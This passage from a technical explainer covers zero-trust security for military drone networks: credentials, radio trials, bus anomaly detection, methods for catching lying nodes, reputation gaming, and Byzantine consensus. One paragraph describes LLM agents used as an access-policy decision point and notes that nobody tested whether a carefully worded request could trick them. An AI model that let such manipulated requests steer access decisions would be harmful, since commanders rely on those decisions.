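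Signing blocks senders who don't have the key, but it does much less against a captured node. A node that can check one of these signatures can also produce one, because both use the same key. PX4 stores the key on the drone's removable memory card. If the whole example force shared one key, an enemy who took the card from drone 7 could forge orders to the other eleven drones. Separate keys for each drone would prevent that, and the MAVLink specification allows them, but a signature still doesn't show which commands its sender may give, so anyone with the right key can send any command.

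### Identity and authority in NC2S

The New Command and Control System (NC2S), a Portuguese design that Rebolo and colleagues built, fills this gap by separating a node's identity from its permissions.

A certificate establishes identity. It is a signed file that ties a node's name and network address to its public key, with a start and an end date. An office called the certificate authority signs one for every node. Authority comes from a credential, which the senior commander's terminal signs for one link in one direction, such as from station B to drone 7. A credential contains:

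- the kind of link, for example station to drone
- the public key of the node that opens the link
- the public key of the node that accepts it
- a "capacity string", which lists the permitted operations
- the times at which the credential starts and expires
- the commander's signature over everything above

Because the credential names both public keys, a thief who copies B's credential for drone 7 cannot use it on drone 8, and cannot use it at all without B's private key. A mission file on every node lists the types of message that the holder of each capacity string may send or receive. Rebolo and colleagues modelled these permissions on a NATO standard that defines levels of control over a drone, from receiving its data to flying it.

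Before the mission, staff gather all the nodes in a secure place and load each one with its certificate and private key, the commander's public key, the mission file and two empty revocation lists. These lists will later name any certificates and credentials withdrawn before they expire. NC2S adds a small program, called a proxy, at each end of the link. The proxies wrap and unwrap ordinary MAVLink messages, so the commercial ground-control program and the drone's autopilot run unmodified.

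### One order, step by step

Suppose the commander wants drone 7 to move to the north end of the bridge. Station B and the drone first have to open a link:

1. They exchange certificates. Each checks that the certificate authority signed the other's certificate, that it is in date, that the name and address match, and that it is not on the revocation list.
2. Station B sends its credential, and the drone makes six checks. It must hold a revocation list that is itself in date. The credential must be of the right kind for the link, carry the commander's valid signature, cover the present time, name the two public keys actually in use, and be absent from the revocation list.
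3. The two nodes compare clocks. They then calculate a shared secret and derive two session keys from it, one for each direction.

The order itself can now travel:

4. The commander's terminal sends the instruction to station B over a link that the two opened in the same way. The crew enters the new position in the ground-control program.
5. Station B's proxy wraps the resulting MAVLink message. It adds one byte for the message type, an eight-byte timestamp and a 16-byte authentication code, which it calculates from the whole message and the session key. The code does the job of a signature, but both ends hold the same key, as in MAVLink signing. Here, however, the key belongs to a single link.
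6. The drone's proxy recalculates the code and discards the message if the two differ. It also discards duplicates and any message whose timestamp falls outside the 400-millisecond window. Then it checks the message type against B's permissions.
7. The proxy unwraps the message and hands it to the autopilot.

The drone's proxy is the enforcement point. The commander made most of the decision earlier by signing the credential, so the drone does not have to contact the command post before it obeys.

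This arrangement leaves three gaps. First, the commander's instruction goes no further than station B, so the drone can confirm that the commander gave B the right to steer it, but cannot detect when B's crew is told to send it north and sends it south. Second, the last check covers a message's type but not its content, so it cannot distinguish a position over the bridge from one over an enemy airfield. A geofence monitor on the drone might catch the airfield position. Third, the autopilot accepts whatever the proxy passes on, so the inside of the drone remains an implicit trust zone, and the proxy needs its own protected partition.

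### Handing a drone from one station to another

If station B has to move, station A must take over drone 7. NC2S has two procedures for this. When A has no link to the drone, the commander's terminal broadcasts a new revocation list that cancels B's credential, then signs a credential for A. A then opens a new link to the drone. The commander would also use this procedure to take a drone away from a suspect station.

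The second procedure applies when two stations are already connected to the drone. The terminal sends replacement credentials that give A control and limit B to monitoring. All the certificates and session keys stay valid, so neither station has to repeat the handshake.

### The trials over Wi-Fi and tactical radio

Rebolo and colleagues tested a prototype on three rugged laptops, which stood in for the commander's terminal and the ground stations, and a tablet, which stood in for the drone. They first ran every link over Wi-Fi, then moved the command links to the HR-5000H, a tactical radio made by Rohde & Schwarz, and kept the link between station and drone on Wi-Fi. They ran each connection and handover test seven times.

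| Measurement | Wi-Fi | HR-5000H on the command links | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip of a test packet | 5.5 ms | 840–968 ms | about 150–175 times |
| Opening a link from commander to station | 298 ms | 16.1 s | about 54 times |
| Opening a link from commander to deputy commander | 195 ms | 16.5 s | about 85 times |
| Opening a link to the drone through a station | 275 ms | 1.19 s | about 4 times |
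| Handover by revocation | 275–304 ms | 1.20–1.82 s | about 4–6 times |
| Handover by changed permissions | 49–87 ms | 0.97–1.84 s | about 20 times |

Rebolo and colleagues describe the radio as roughly two orders of magnitude slower, but this is true only of the raw round trip and, more loosely, of the commander's own connections. Opening a link takes many exchanges, and 16 seconds is about as long as 18 round trips. Handovers slow down much less because only short messages cross the radio, while the long handshake between station and drone stays on Wi-Fi.

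The handover figures are ranges because the team timed the parts separately. The lower figure applies if the parts overlap completely, and the upper one if they run one after another. Neither includes the time a person needs to press the buttons. Changing permissions is clearly quicker than revoking and reconnecting over Wi-Fi, but over the radio the two take about equally long in the worst case. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers about 36 metres in 1.8 seconds, which is tolerable over open ground but less so near a geofence.

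Capacity was a tighter limit than delay. The HR-5000H radio carried just under 5 kilobits per second. Messages from commander to station needed only about 250 bits per second, but the drone's reports to its station needed about 32 kilobits per second, more than six times the radio's capacity. Rebolo and colleagues conclude that the radio should carry only command traffic and that drones need a faster link. Their prototype used Wi-Fi for this, which has a short range and is easy to disrupt, as the attacks on the TurtleBot3 showed.

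A message took about 0.4 seconds to cross this slow radio link, as long as the replay window itself, so a receiver that applied the limit strictly would reject a large share of genuine orders. The worst loss in the radio trials was only 1.29 percent, so the receivers must have allowed for the usual delay somehow, perhaps when they compared clocks. A force that changes radios would have to reset this allowance. Too narrow a window makes drones reject genuine orders, while too wide a window lets an enemy block an order, record it and deliver it late. MAVLink, by contrast, accepts signed messages up to a minute old, provided they are newer than the last one received.

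### What a captured station can still do

Nobody attacked the prototype during these trials. Rebolo and colleagues instead argue informally for its security, taking each attack in turn. Their argument is convincing for attacks by an outsider, who cannot forge an authentication code without a session key or open a link without a certificate and a credential. It is weaker for attacks by an enemy who controls a real node. It does not cover attacks on the certificate authority or the senior commander's terminal, because the design assumes that both can be trusted.

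Every zero-trust network has some such foundation. *TrustZero* (2025) concludes that a system cannot eliminate trust completely and can only establish it in a controlled way. In NC2S, the certificate authority generates every node's private key, so an intruder there could impersonate any node. Rebolo and colleagues call both foundations "offline", but this seems inconsistent with the rest of the design, because the commander's terminal must be on the network to send credentials and revocations, and the authority must issue new certificates on demand during the mission. For the equivalent components in an office network, Rose and colleagues recommend logging and auditing every change, which helps to find an intruder but may not stop the first false order.

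A captured station is the more likely case, and its orders pass every check on the drone until its credentials expire. If station B's credentials run for six hours and the enemy captures it after one, the enemy could fly drones 7 to 12 for up to five hours unless somebody notices. The commander can shorten that period by signing shorter-lived credentials, but must then renew them more often.

Regularly renewing session keys should hardly hinder this enemy, although Rebolo and colleagues also count it among the limits on the damage. The nodes derive each new key from the same shared secret, which the captor has.

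### Least privilege and microsegmentation

Since a stolen credential works until somebody stops it, the main defence is to make each credential worth less. Least privilege means giving a node only the permissions that its present task requires. Microsegmentation means dividing the network into small zones, each behind its own enforcement point, so that access to one zone does not give access to the next. In the example force, the two principles affect how many drones an enemy gains by capturing station B:

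- With one shared MAVLink key, the enemy can command all twelve.
- With NC2S credentials for each station's own drones, the enemy can command six.
- If the commander signs credentials only for the two drones that B has in the air, the enemy can command two.
- If B needs only pictures from one of those two, the commander can limit that credential to monitoring, and the enemy can command one.

The same method works between allies. A literature review also called *Zero Trust Architecture* (2025) describes a proposal for coalition networks in which each country checks every request from its partners and none has to trust another's network. An allied liaison officer could watch drone 3's camera but not steer the drone.

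Narrow permissions take more work to issue, although the radio can handle the extra traffic. An NC2S credential is about 145 bytes long before its list of permissions, so sending one over the HR-5000H takes roughly a quarter of a second. Predicting which permissions a crew will need is harder. If drone 8 crashes while the commander is out of contact, and B has no credential for drone 9, the crew cannot launch a replacement. A commander who fears this will sign broader credentials than the current task needs, and a captor would gain the extra permissions.

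Least privilege also lets an enemy who takes over a station or account do whatever its job requires. Rose and colleagues expect attackers to target accounts that already have the access they want. Station B's job is to steer drones, so no sensible permissions can stop its captor from steering at least one.

### Can a front-line unit afford all this checking?

Critics of using zero trust on the front line object that continuous checking needs computing power, trained staff and connectivity, and that a small unit under fire may be short of all three.

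Computing power is the smallest of these concerns. In the NC2S trials, laptops and a tablet took between 1 and 2.7 milliseconds to check each message. A drone's computer is weaker, but Rebolo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, encrypted and authenticated MAVLink traffic. The energy used by the checks also matters little on a flying drone. Shelby (2026), in *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT*, estimates that a survey drone that changes radio networks several times in 90 minutes would use about 3 joules to prove its identity again, from a battery that holds at least 36,000.

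Staffing is a more serious problem. Before the example force can fly, somebody has to prepare certificates, addresses and a mission file, and sign at least fourteen credentials, one for each drone and one for each of the commander's links to the two stations. A mistake in any of them can leave a drone unable to take orders from its own station. Rose and colleagues expect a new zero-trust system to refuse legitimate requests until its administrators have tuned it. A unit in contact with the enemy cannot put up with that for weeks, as an office can. The Portuguese trials timed only the software, so they don't show how well a tired signals team would manage.

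Some researchers want AI to take over part of this work. In *Agentic-ZTA*, Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) built a policy decision point out of AI agents and ran it in a simulated coalition network. Each agent had its own field, such as identities, certificates or signs of attack. In one case, a drone presented a certificate copied from another drone. The certificate agent found it genuine and in date, but the identity agent detected that the same certificate was already in use in a second session, and the system refused the request.

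A simpler method did better overall. On 160 invented requests, half of which deserved refusal, the agents decided 95 percent correctly and wrongly approved three. They took between 45 and 134 seconds per request. A conventional program that applied the same policies as fixed rules got all 160 right, in under a millisecond each. The test favoured the fixed rules because it included no attacks that they didn't cover, and handling such attacks is the main reason to use AI here. The agents would also get faster, since the team ran Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, without a graphics processor. But Roy and colleagues did not test whether an enemy could trick the agents with a carefully worded request, and a drone should not wait for the agents' decision before obeying an order to turn back. For now, such agents look better suited to drafting mission files and credentials that a person checks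 before the mission.

The strongest objection is that enforcement points in NIST's model need a working connection to the decision point. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who cuts this connection can halt an organisation's work. If the example force kept its only decision point at the command post, an enemy could stop every new request from both stations by jamming the hilltop relay, without breaking any keys.

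Shelby notes that the Pentagon has told all its services to adopt zero trust by 2027, and that a drone can stay in contact but lose its trusted status. This can happen because each kind of radio network identifies its members differently and usually doesn't accept another network's proof of identity. In a worked example, a drone moves from a mobile-phone network to LoRaWAN, a slow, long-range radio system for sensors. Its trust score falls from 0.82 to 0.24 and, after it identifies itself again, recovers only to 0.50, below the 0.6 required by the policy. The drone spends about 53 percent of the whole flight below the limit, and a strict policy would cut off its data link for all of that time. Shelby chose these scores by judgement rather than measuring them, so the percentages mean little. Even so, a rule written for good networks can ground a drone that nobody has attacked.

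Designers have three main responses, all of which move the decision closer to the drone. The simplest is cached policy, in which each node stores the rules and keeps applying them when it is cut off. NC2S does this with its mission file. However, a node with old rules may allow something the commander has since forbidden.

A receiver can check the signature on an offline credential without contacting whoever issued it. Shelby proposes similar signed tokens that a drone could carry from one radio network to another, and estimates that they would cut the delay when it switches from about 6.2 seconds to 2.1. At its slowest setting, LoRaWAN carries only 51 bytes per message, so a credential as long as the NC2S one would need at least three messages. A thief can also use a stolen offline credential until the drone receives notice that it has been revoked, which may take a long time on a jammed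 network.

The remaining option is to set up local decision points. A deputy at station A with the power to sign credentials could keep six drones working after the link to the command post had failed. Each extra signer gives the enemy one more terminal worth capturing, so the senior commander would have to limit what a deputy may sign, for instance to credentials for A's own drones that last no longer than an hour. In NC2S, deputy commanders can currently pass credentials on but cannot issue them. Rebolo and colleagues list letting deputies issue credentials as future work, because a force that loses its senior commander's terminal cannot issue new ones.

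## How can a network tell that one of its nodes is lying?

If station B is captured, it still passes every credential check, so a network has to keep judging its members by their behaviour after they join, as *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) recommends.

A node may be lying if it breaks the communication rules, sends traffic that departs from its usual pattern, reports something that conflicts with physics or with another sensor, or has a poor record. These signs seldom show whether the node is lying or faulty. In *Swarm Oracle* (2025), a study of how robots can agree on what they observe, a robot with a dirty sensor looks the same as one that deliberately sends false readings. The other nodes should discount the readings in both cases, but the commander still needs to know the cause to decide whether to have the sensor cleaned or cancel the robot's credentials.

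### Traffic inside an aircraft

Researchers have closely studied unusual traffic on MIL-STD-1553, a military standard for the data bus, the shared cable that connects an aircraft's computers. The Pentagon published it in 1973, and the F-16 and F-35 use it. One computer, the bus controller, issues all the commands, and up to 31 remote terminals respond when addressed. The standard has no authentication, so any device on the cable can pose as the controller. Rogers and Rasmussen warn in *Targeted Detection for Attacks on the MIL−STD−1553 Bus* that one forged message can disable a terminal or engage a weapon. The protocol's strict rules also make forgeries easier to spot. Their detector used those rules to recognise a false controller with 100 percent accuracy, and the protocol's standard error flags to recognise forged replies.

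Other detectors learn what normal traffic looks like. The controller calls on the terminals in a fixed cycle, so the traffic is very regular. Harlow, Lachine and Roberge, in *Anomaly Detection for the MIL-STD-1553B Multiplex Data Bus Using an LSTM Autoencoder*, trained a neural network to compress and then reconstruct recordings of normal traffic. It reconstructs unfamiliar traffic badly, so a large error raises an alarm. The detector caught all 15 attacks in the test recordings and raised no false alarms. An earlier detector also caught every attack it faced, but its estimate of when an attack started or ended was typically off by about 10 seconds, which left an investigator some 10,000 messages to read. In the first test scenario, the neural network's estimates were off by no more than about six messages. The test used a bench with simulated terminals, though, and was fairly easy because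 four of the five kinds of attack only blocked communication.

Levy, Maman and colleagues (2022) point out in *AnoMili* that a detector based only on timing misses a forged message sent at a normal moment. They measured voltages instead. Every device adds a little resistance and capacitance to the cable, so a new device changes the signals even if it only listens. On two test benches with real bus hardware, their system detected every added device without a false alarm and identified the sender of a message with more than 99.45 percent accuracy. But voltages drift as conditions change, so the system has to keep relearning what is normal. An attacker could use this relearning to make the system accept wrong values, which the researchers rely on their check for new devices to prevent.

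A faulty altimeter could report a height 300 metres too high while still sending its messages on schedule, in the right format and from its own place on the cable. The timing and voltage detectors would miss this error, so the aircraft needs a second source of height data to catch it.

### Reports that contradict physics

Suppose drone 7 reports a truck at the bridge and, ten seconds later, reports the same truck two kilometres away. The truck would have to travel at 200 metres per second, so station B can reject at least one report without knowing where the truck is. Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale*, wrote four such tests for robots that follow a moving target. A robot accuses the sender of a report if any of these is true:

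- The report came from too far away to have crossed the network in the time since the sighting.
- The robot is close enough to see the reported target but sees nothing.
- The robot sees the target itself, too far from the reported position for the target to have moved there.
- Two reports from the same sender imply that the target moved faster than it can.

A node can also check whether a radio signal comes from the direction of the position its sender claims. *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* (Akgün, Aydın and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work that makes this comparison. Measuring a signal's direction can also expose one transmitter that poses as several drones. Because each node relies on its own antenna rather than other nodes' opinions, the method can work even when most nodes are lying. Akgün and colleagues simulated a network of 20 honest nodes and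 30 malicious ones.

A careful liar can keep its reports physically possible. If drone 7 invents a convoy approaching at 15 metres per second behind a hill, none of the four rules will expose the lie until another drone looks behind the hill. These checks therefore need overlapping sensors, which reduces the total area the drones can watch.

### DRUID and the dishonest relay

A node that relays messages can also alter them. An authentication code like the one in NC2S lets the receiver detect the change, but if the message passed through several relays, the receiver cannot tell which one altered it. *DRUID* (Farina, Salvato and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to identify that relay.

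DRUID relies on secret sharing, which splits a message into pieces called shares. In the tested version, any two shares are enough to rebuild the message, but one alone reveals nothing about it. The sender sends each share by a different route, and the routes have no relays in common. With a further calculation, the receiver can identify which share was altered, and therefore which route contains the bad drone.

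Suppose station A sends a message to station B, and the share that travelled through drones 1, 2, 3 and 4 arrives altered. The share that went through drones 7, 8 and 9 is intact. The search then works like this:

1. Station A sends a test share along the safe route until it reaches a drone within radio range of drone 3. That drone passes it across, and it continues through drones 3 and 4 to station B.
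2. Station B reports the result over the safe route. If the share arrived altered, the culprit is drone 3 or 4. Otherwise it is drone 1 or 2.
3. Another test, which joins the suspect route one drone later or earlier, separates the remaining two.
4. If no safe drone is close enough to make the link, station A moves drones on the safe route towards the suspect route and tries again.

Farina and colleagues simulated 10,000 networks of 50 drones, with different radio ranges and route lengths. An earlier scheme, SpiderMiners, identified the bad drone in 54.1 percent of 178,731 usable cases. Better use of the available test routes raised this to 83.1 percent, and moving the drones raised it to 97.1 percent. When the drones had to move, the median search took about 6.6 seconds. The simulated drones flew at 1 metre per second in a square only 50 metres wide, with a standard radio range of 10 metres.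 If the range were a kilometre and every distance grew in proportion, the median search would take about half a minute at 20 metres per second.

DRUID works only if the drones otherwise stay roughly still and there are at least two separate routes. Farina and colleagues excluded about 71,000 of 250,000 combinations because the network contained no suitable pair of drones. In the example force, all traffic between the command post and the stations passes through one hilltop relay, so DRUID could not test that relay.

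DRUID also assumes a single bad drone that does not react to the search. Farina and colleagues conclude that DRUID can never blame an honest drone, but this holds only if the culprit alters every test share it handles. If the culprit is drone 4 and it passes on the first test share unaltered, the search moves to drones 1 and 2 and eventually blames one of them.

### What an accusation proves

DRUID finds drones that alter other nodes' messages. Detecting a drone that invents its own reports requires a different method, and other drones may be the only observers. Wardega and colleagues designed the Decentralized Blocklist Protocol (DBP) for this problem. It lets robots accuse one another and determine which ones to ignore without a central authority.

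Before deployment, a trusted authority gives each robot an identity, so a liar cannot invent extra accusers. A robot that catches another breaking one of the rules above broadcasts a signed accusation, and honest robots pass on every accusation they receive. Liars can also accuse honest robots. In Boston University's account of the project, Wenchao Li, one of the designers, says this is part of what makes the problem hard.

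Wardega and colleagues assume that an honest robot never accuses another honest robot. So if robot 3 accuses robot 6, at least one of them is bad. The accusation doesn't show whether it is 3, 6 or both, because a bad robot may make false accusations.

Each robot represents the accusations as a graph, with a dot for every robot and a line between each accuser and the robot it accuses. It then finds a maximum matching, which is the largest possible set of lines in which no robot appears twice. The robot ignores observations from every robot in the matching, accusers and accused alike. All honest robots run the same algorithm, so they block the same robots once they have received the same accusations.

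This can silence at most F honest robots, where F is the number of bad robots. Every line in the graph touches at least one bad robot, and no robot appears twice in a matching, so a matching can contain at most F lines. It therefore blocks at most 2F robots. Each line has at most one honest robot, so at most F of the blocked robots are honest.

For the algorithm to block every liar, any group of k liars must have exchanged accusations with at least k honest robots between them. This is Hall's marriage condition. When it holds, the algorithm can pair each liar with a different honest robot, so it blocks all F liars and exactly F honest robots.

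### Seven robots, two liars

Wardega and colleagues illustrate the protocol with seven robots, numbered 0 to 6, that are looking for a target. Robots 1 and 6 are bad and report false positions. Robot 3 is honest and can see the target. Robots 0 and 5 travel to the false positions given by 1 and 6 and find nothing. The honest robots then make four accusations:

- 0 accuses 1
- 5 accuses 6
- 3 accuses 1
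- 3 accuses 6

No matching can have more than two lines, because every line includes robot 1 or robot 6. The algorithm picks 3–6 and 0–1, so the swarm blocks robots 0, 1, 3 and 6. This blocks both liars, but also two honest robots, including the only one that saw the target. The swarm still counts reports from robots 2, 4 and 5. Robots 0 and 3 still move with the swarm and forward other robots' messages, but their own sightings no longer count.

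Two other choices were equally large. Choosing pairs 0–1 and 5–6 would have kept robot 3, while choosing 3–1 and 5–6 would have lost it. The algorithm does not consider which robot has the best view. An enemy who knows this might have a captured drone accuse the drone with the best view of the bridge. The enemy would lose the captured drone's influence but might deprive the force of that view at the right moment.

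A liar gains nothing by accusing everyone, because a matching can include each drone only once. The number of drones whose reports count still falls quickly as the number of liars grows. If three of twelve drones are lying, the protocol may leave six that count, and if six are lying, it may leave none.

### The simulations

Wardega and colleagues ran three tasks in a robot simulator. In two of them, some honest robots were anchors, meaning they had a reliable source of time or position.

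| Task | Honest robots | Bad robots | What the bad robots did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a target | 200 | 100 | Reported a target about 0.4 m from themselves | Every liar blocked by about step 200 or 400 |
| Setting clocks | 100, including 50 anchors | 45 | Sent times 1,000 steps ahead | Every liar blocked by about step 400 |
| Finding their own positions | 120, including 80 anchors | 50 | Shifted their positions by up to 20 m along each axis | Errors near 20 m at first, normal after blocking |

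Wardega and colleagues report two figures for the first task, 200 and 400 steps. The robots' controllers run 30 times a second, so if each run is one step, the liars could mislead the swarm for between 7 and 13 seconds. In the clock task, the liars threw honest robots' clocks off by the full 1,000 steps.

These results are impressive for swarms in which about three robots in ten were bad. One honest robot that sees the target can inform the whole swarm, as long as the swarm has not blocked it, whereas W-MSR, an older averaging method, needs more honest observers than there are liars. However, with 100 liars, the protocol could have blocked as many as 100 of the 200 honest robots. A swarm that large can spare half its honest robots more easily than a force of twelve drones can.

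The honest robots must also receive each other's accusations even if all the bad ones refuse to pass them on. If the hilltop relay is the only link between station A's drones and station B's drones, a bad relay could stop accusations from passing between the two groups. The groups might then keep different blocklists, and some liars could remain unblocked.

### When an honest drone accuses wrongly

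The bound depends on the assumption that honest robots never accuse one another, but on a battlefield they often would. Suppose a spoofer shifts drone 7's apparent position by 200 metres. Drone 3 truthfully reports tanks on the bridge. Drone 7 calculates that it should see them, sees an empty field, and accuses drone 3. Smoke or mud on a lens could also cause a false accusation.

The accusation adds a line between two honest drones. If no other accusation involves them, the maximum matching must include that line, and the force ignores both drones although neither is lying. In general, with F bad robots and E wrongful accusations, a matching can have up to F + E lines, and the force may ignore as many as F + 2E honest robots. Six wrongful accusations between six separate pairs would make it ignore all twelve drones.

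One could count the spoofed drone as bad. The theorem would then hold, but it would not protect the force, because F would include every drone with a blocked camera or a wrong position. Wardega and colleagues leave wrongful accusations to future work. Until someone solves that problem, a designer could require an accuser to allow for errors in its own position and vision, though small lies would then go undetected.

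### Why most alarms may be false

Detectors make mistakes, and honest nodes usually far outnumber bad ones. Suppose a large force has 200 nodes, of which 2 are bad, and tests every node once a minute. The test catches a bad node 95 percent of the time and wrongly flags an honest one 1 percent of the time. One round produces, on average:

- 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 true alarms
- 198 × 0.01 = 1.98 false alarms

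An alarm therefore has only about an even chance of indicating a bad node. This is the base-rate problem. When bad nodes are rare, even a low rate of false alarms on the many honest ones produces as many alarms as the bad nodes do.

Repeating the test makes matters worse if one alarm is enough to expel a node. An honest node gets through 60 independent rounds without an alarm with probability 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.547. After an hour, the test has therefore flagged about 90 of the 198 honest nodes (45 percent) at least once. Expelling every flagged node would remove nearly half the honest nodes to get rid of two bad ones.

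A MIL-STD-1553 bus may carry about 1,000 messages a second. If a detector as accurate as Levy and colleagues' (99.45 percent) judged each message alone, it could be wrong five or six times a second. The pilot would soon ignore it, as operators in the GAO review had stopped looking at an alarm that was always red.

### Thresholds and accumulated evidence

The usual remedy is to wait for several alarms before acting. With the same test and 60 rounds, the average number of honest nodes that the network wrongly condemns falls quickly as the threshold rises:

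| Alarms required | Honest nodes condemned out of 198 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90 |
| 2 | 24 |
| 3 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.07 |

A bad node that misbehaves in every round usually collects five alarms within six rounds, so the delay is only a few minutes. The calculation assumes that errors are independent from round to round, but a drone with a dirty lens may fail every round and collect five alarms as fast as a lying node. A second test of a different kind helps more. If it has the same error rates as the first and errs independently of it, applying it to the nodes flagged in one round leaves, on average, about 1.8 true alarms and 0.02 false ones.

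Akgün and colleagues replace the fixed threshold with one that grows. Each node scores every message from a neighbour for trustworthiness, keeps a running total for each neighbour, and ignores any whose total falls below the highest by more than the threshold. Chance differences between honest neighbours' totals grow roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, while a steady liar's shortfall grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A threshold that grows at a rate in between eventually separates the two, and the chance of misjudging a neighbour shrinks almost exponentially. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) also has each robot give its neighbours' values little weight in the early rounds, when evidence is thin, so that an undetected liar can do little damage.

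A reputation score summarizes a node's past behavior in one number. In the beta reputation system, the usual formula is (good acts + 1) ÷ (all acts + 2), so a new node starts at 0.5. *Hybrid MAC Protocol with Integrated Multi-Layered Security for Resource-Constrained UAV Swarm Communications* (2025) uses such a system to find drones that drop other nodes' messages or break the rules for sharing a radio channel. In simulation, it suppressed about 80 percent of the malicious drones early on. With 100 drones, the network still delivered only 70 percent of its messages under attack, compared with 92 percent when there was no attack.

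### Behaving well until it matters

A long record of good behaviour can protect a traitor. Suppose drone 7 has behaved well 98 times and then tells five lies. Its reputation score falls only from 0.99 to 0.94, whereas five lies would lower a newcomer's score to 0.14. Drone 7 would have to lie 99 times before its score fell below 0.5. Designers can give old evidence less weight so that the score reacts faster, but then a liar can also restore its score faster.

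Counting alarms has the same weakness. With a threshold of five alarms in 60 rounds, a node that lies in only three of those rounds escapes about nine times in ten. The guarantee from Akgün and colleagues also holds only if liars attack often enough, which means about 690 dishonest messages in the first 3,600 if a dishonest message scores on average 0.5 lower than an honest one. The method may well catch less active liars, but it isn't guaranteed to. An enemy who has captured station B may need to send only one false order, when vehicles start to cross the bridge. Accumulated evidence cannot prevent the first false order, so the most dangerous orders need a check before anyone carries them out.

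An adversary may also exploit the trust threshold. *Context-Aware Trust Management for Autonomous Networks* (Cho, Abdelrazek and El Malki, 2026) proposes a system for mobile-phone networks that adjusts this threshold over time. If a component's current and past scores both fall short, the system may lower the threshold to keep an essential service running. With a threshold of 0.70 and steps of 0.05, a component stuck at 0.60 would pass after two adjustments without improving. That may suit a mobile-phone network, but in a military network it would reward an enemy who degrades a node slowly.

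Published thresholds are even easier to exploit. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated robots that estimate what share of a floor is white. The true share was 0.25. An earlier system rejected any estimate more than 0.10 from the swarm's average, so "smart" liars reported 0.09 below the average. The system accepted their reports, which lowered the average, and the liars then reported 0.09 below the new average, dragging it towards zero.

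### Turning the honest nodes against each other

Zakir and colleagues replaced the public threshold with a vote. Each robot applies its own private test and submits a list of suspects, and the swarm expels any robot named on at least half the lists. This hides the tests from liars, but the liars can also vote, and in the simulations they named the honest robots whose estimates were closest to the average.

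A probation period made a large difference. In one experiment, liars joined a healthy swarm of twelve, and each expulsion let in two more. When newcomers could vote after one acceptable estimate, the liars voted out honest robots and in some cases made up the entire swarm. When newcomers needed ten acceptable estimates, the liars' share still rose as high as 80 percent, but it fell below a third in the last 15 minutes. No new liars entered during those minutes, which made the recovery easier. Trials with eight real robots, with one run per setting, followed a similar pattern.

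The vote also expelled honest robots even when liars had not influenced it. One of the tests treated nearly identical estimates as a sign of collusion, but honest robots converge on similar estimates when they work well. Probation also would not stop an enemy who captures a drone after it has earned the right to vote.

Liars can do harm even without voting if honest drones tend to copy their neighbours. *Securing Cooperative Sensing in UAV Swarms Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) models drones that decide whether a target is present and gradually adopt the behaviour of those around them. In the model, if the liars falsify more than half of their own reports, false reports eventually outnumber true ones, however few liars there are. This happens because honest drones keep copying their neighbours while the liars never change.

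Majority voting then gives the wrong answer. Reputation scores make the problem worse, because a system that rewards agreement with the majority penalises the drones that are still reporting accurately. Ren and colleagues instead predict how far the copying has spread and correct for it. In simulation their method was almost always right, and it stayed above 99 percent accuracy when its assumed parameters were off by up to 20 percent. A real enemy could change tactics enough to make those parameters less accurate than that. A simpler precaution is to have each drone send its original sighting along with any conclusion it has drawn from its neighbours' reports, so that station B can count independent observations rather than copies.

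## How can honest nodes agree while liars remain among them?

Some decisions must be made before there is time to find a liar. Suppose two of the four armed drones fly from station A and two from station B, and the commander wants all four to strike a column on the bridge together. If only one pair attacks, the column scatters and the force loses surprise. The stations must therefore reach the same decision even if some node is lying and nobody yet knows which. Engineers use the term "consensus" for a procedure for settling on one value or decision.

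### Three generals and one traitor

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) described the problem as a story about Byzantine generals who surround a city and communicate by messenger. A commanding general sends an order to the lieutenant generals, and any of them may be a traitor, including the commander. A solution has to meet two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

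Without the second condition, the lieutenants could agree by always staying put.

Three nodes cannot meet both conditions if one of them lies and nobody signs messages. Let the command post be the commander and the two stations its lieutenants. The command post sends each station an order to attack or hold, and the stations then tell each other what they received. Consider two cases:

- The command post is honest and orders both stations to attack. Station B lies and tells A that its order was to hold.
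- The command post lies. It orders A to attack and B to hold, and B truthfully tells A that its order was to hold.

Station A receives the same messages in both cases, so it must act the same way in both. In the first it must attack, because the command post is honest, so it also attacks in the second. In that second case, station B has an order to hold and cannot rule out that the command post is honest and A is the liar, so it holds. One station attacks and the other does not, which breaks the first condition. Further messages do not help, because the liar can keep sending whatever makes the two cases look alike.

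Adding a fourth node, station C, solves the problem. Each station repeats its order to the other two and then follows the majority of the three orders it has received. If C is the liar, A and B each receive two true orders and one false one. If the command post is the liar and tells A and B to attack but C to hold, each station receives two orders to attack and one to hold, so all three attack.

In general, a group that includes f liars needs at least 3f + 1 nodes to reach agreement. That means four nodes for one liar, seven for two and ten for three. The twelve drones alone could tolerate three liars, and all seventeen nodes of the example force could tolerate five. In a later note on *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport credited Shostak with the four-node method and Pease with extending it to larger numbers.

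The nodes also need enough separate routes between them. Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram (2022), in *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control*, explain that to tolerate f liars, every pair needs at least 2f + 1 routes with no intermediate node in common. With one liar and two routes, a receiver may get two different versions of a message and cannot tell which is right. With a third route, it can accept the version that arrives by at least two of them. The example force fails this test because everything between the command post and the stations passes through the hilltop relay, and no number of honest nodes elsewhere can make up for a relay that lies.

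### What signatures change

Signatures remove much of this difficulty, because a liar can no longer misreport what somebody else said. If the command post signs an order to attack, station B cannot turn it into an order to hold. If the command post signs one order to attack and another to hold, the stations can exchange them and see that it lied. They then follow a rule agreed beforehand, such as holding whenever the orders conflict. Three nodes are now enough to tolerate one liar, and the method of Lamport and colleagues works with any number of liars.

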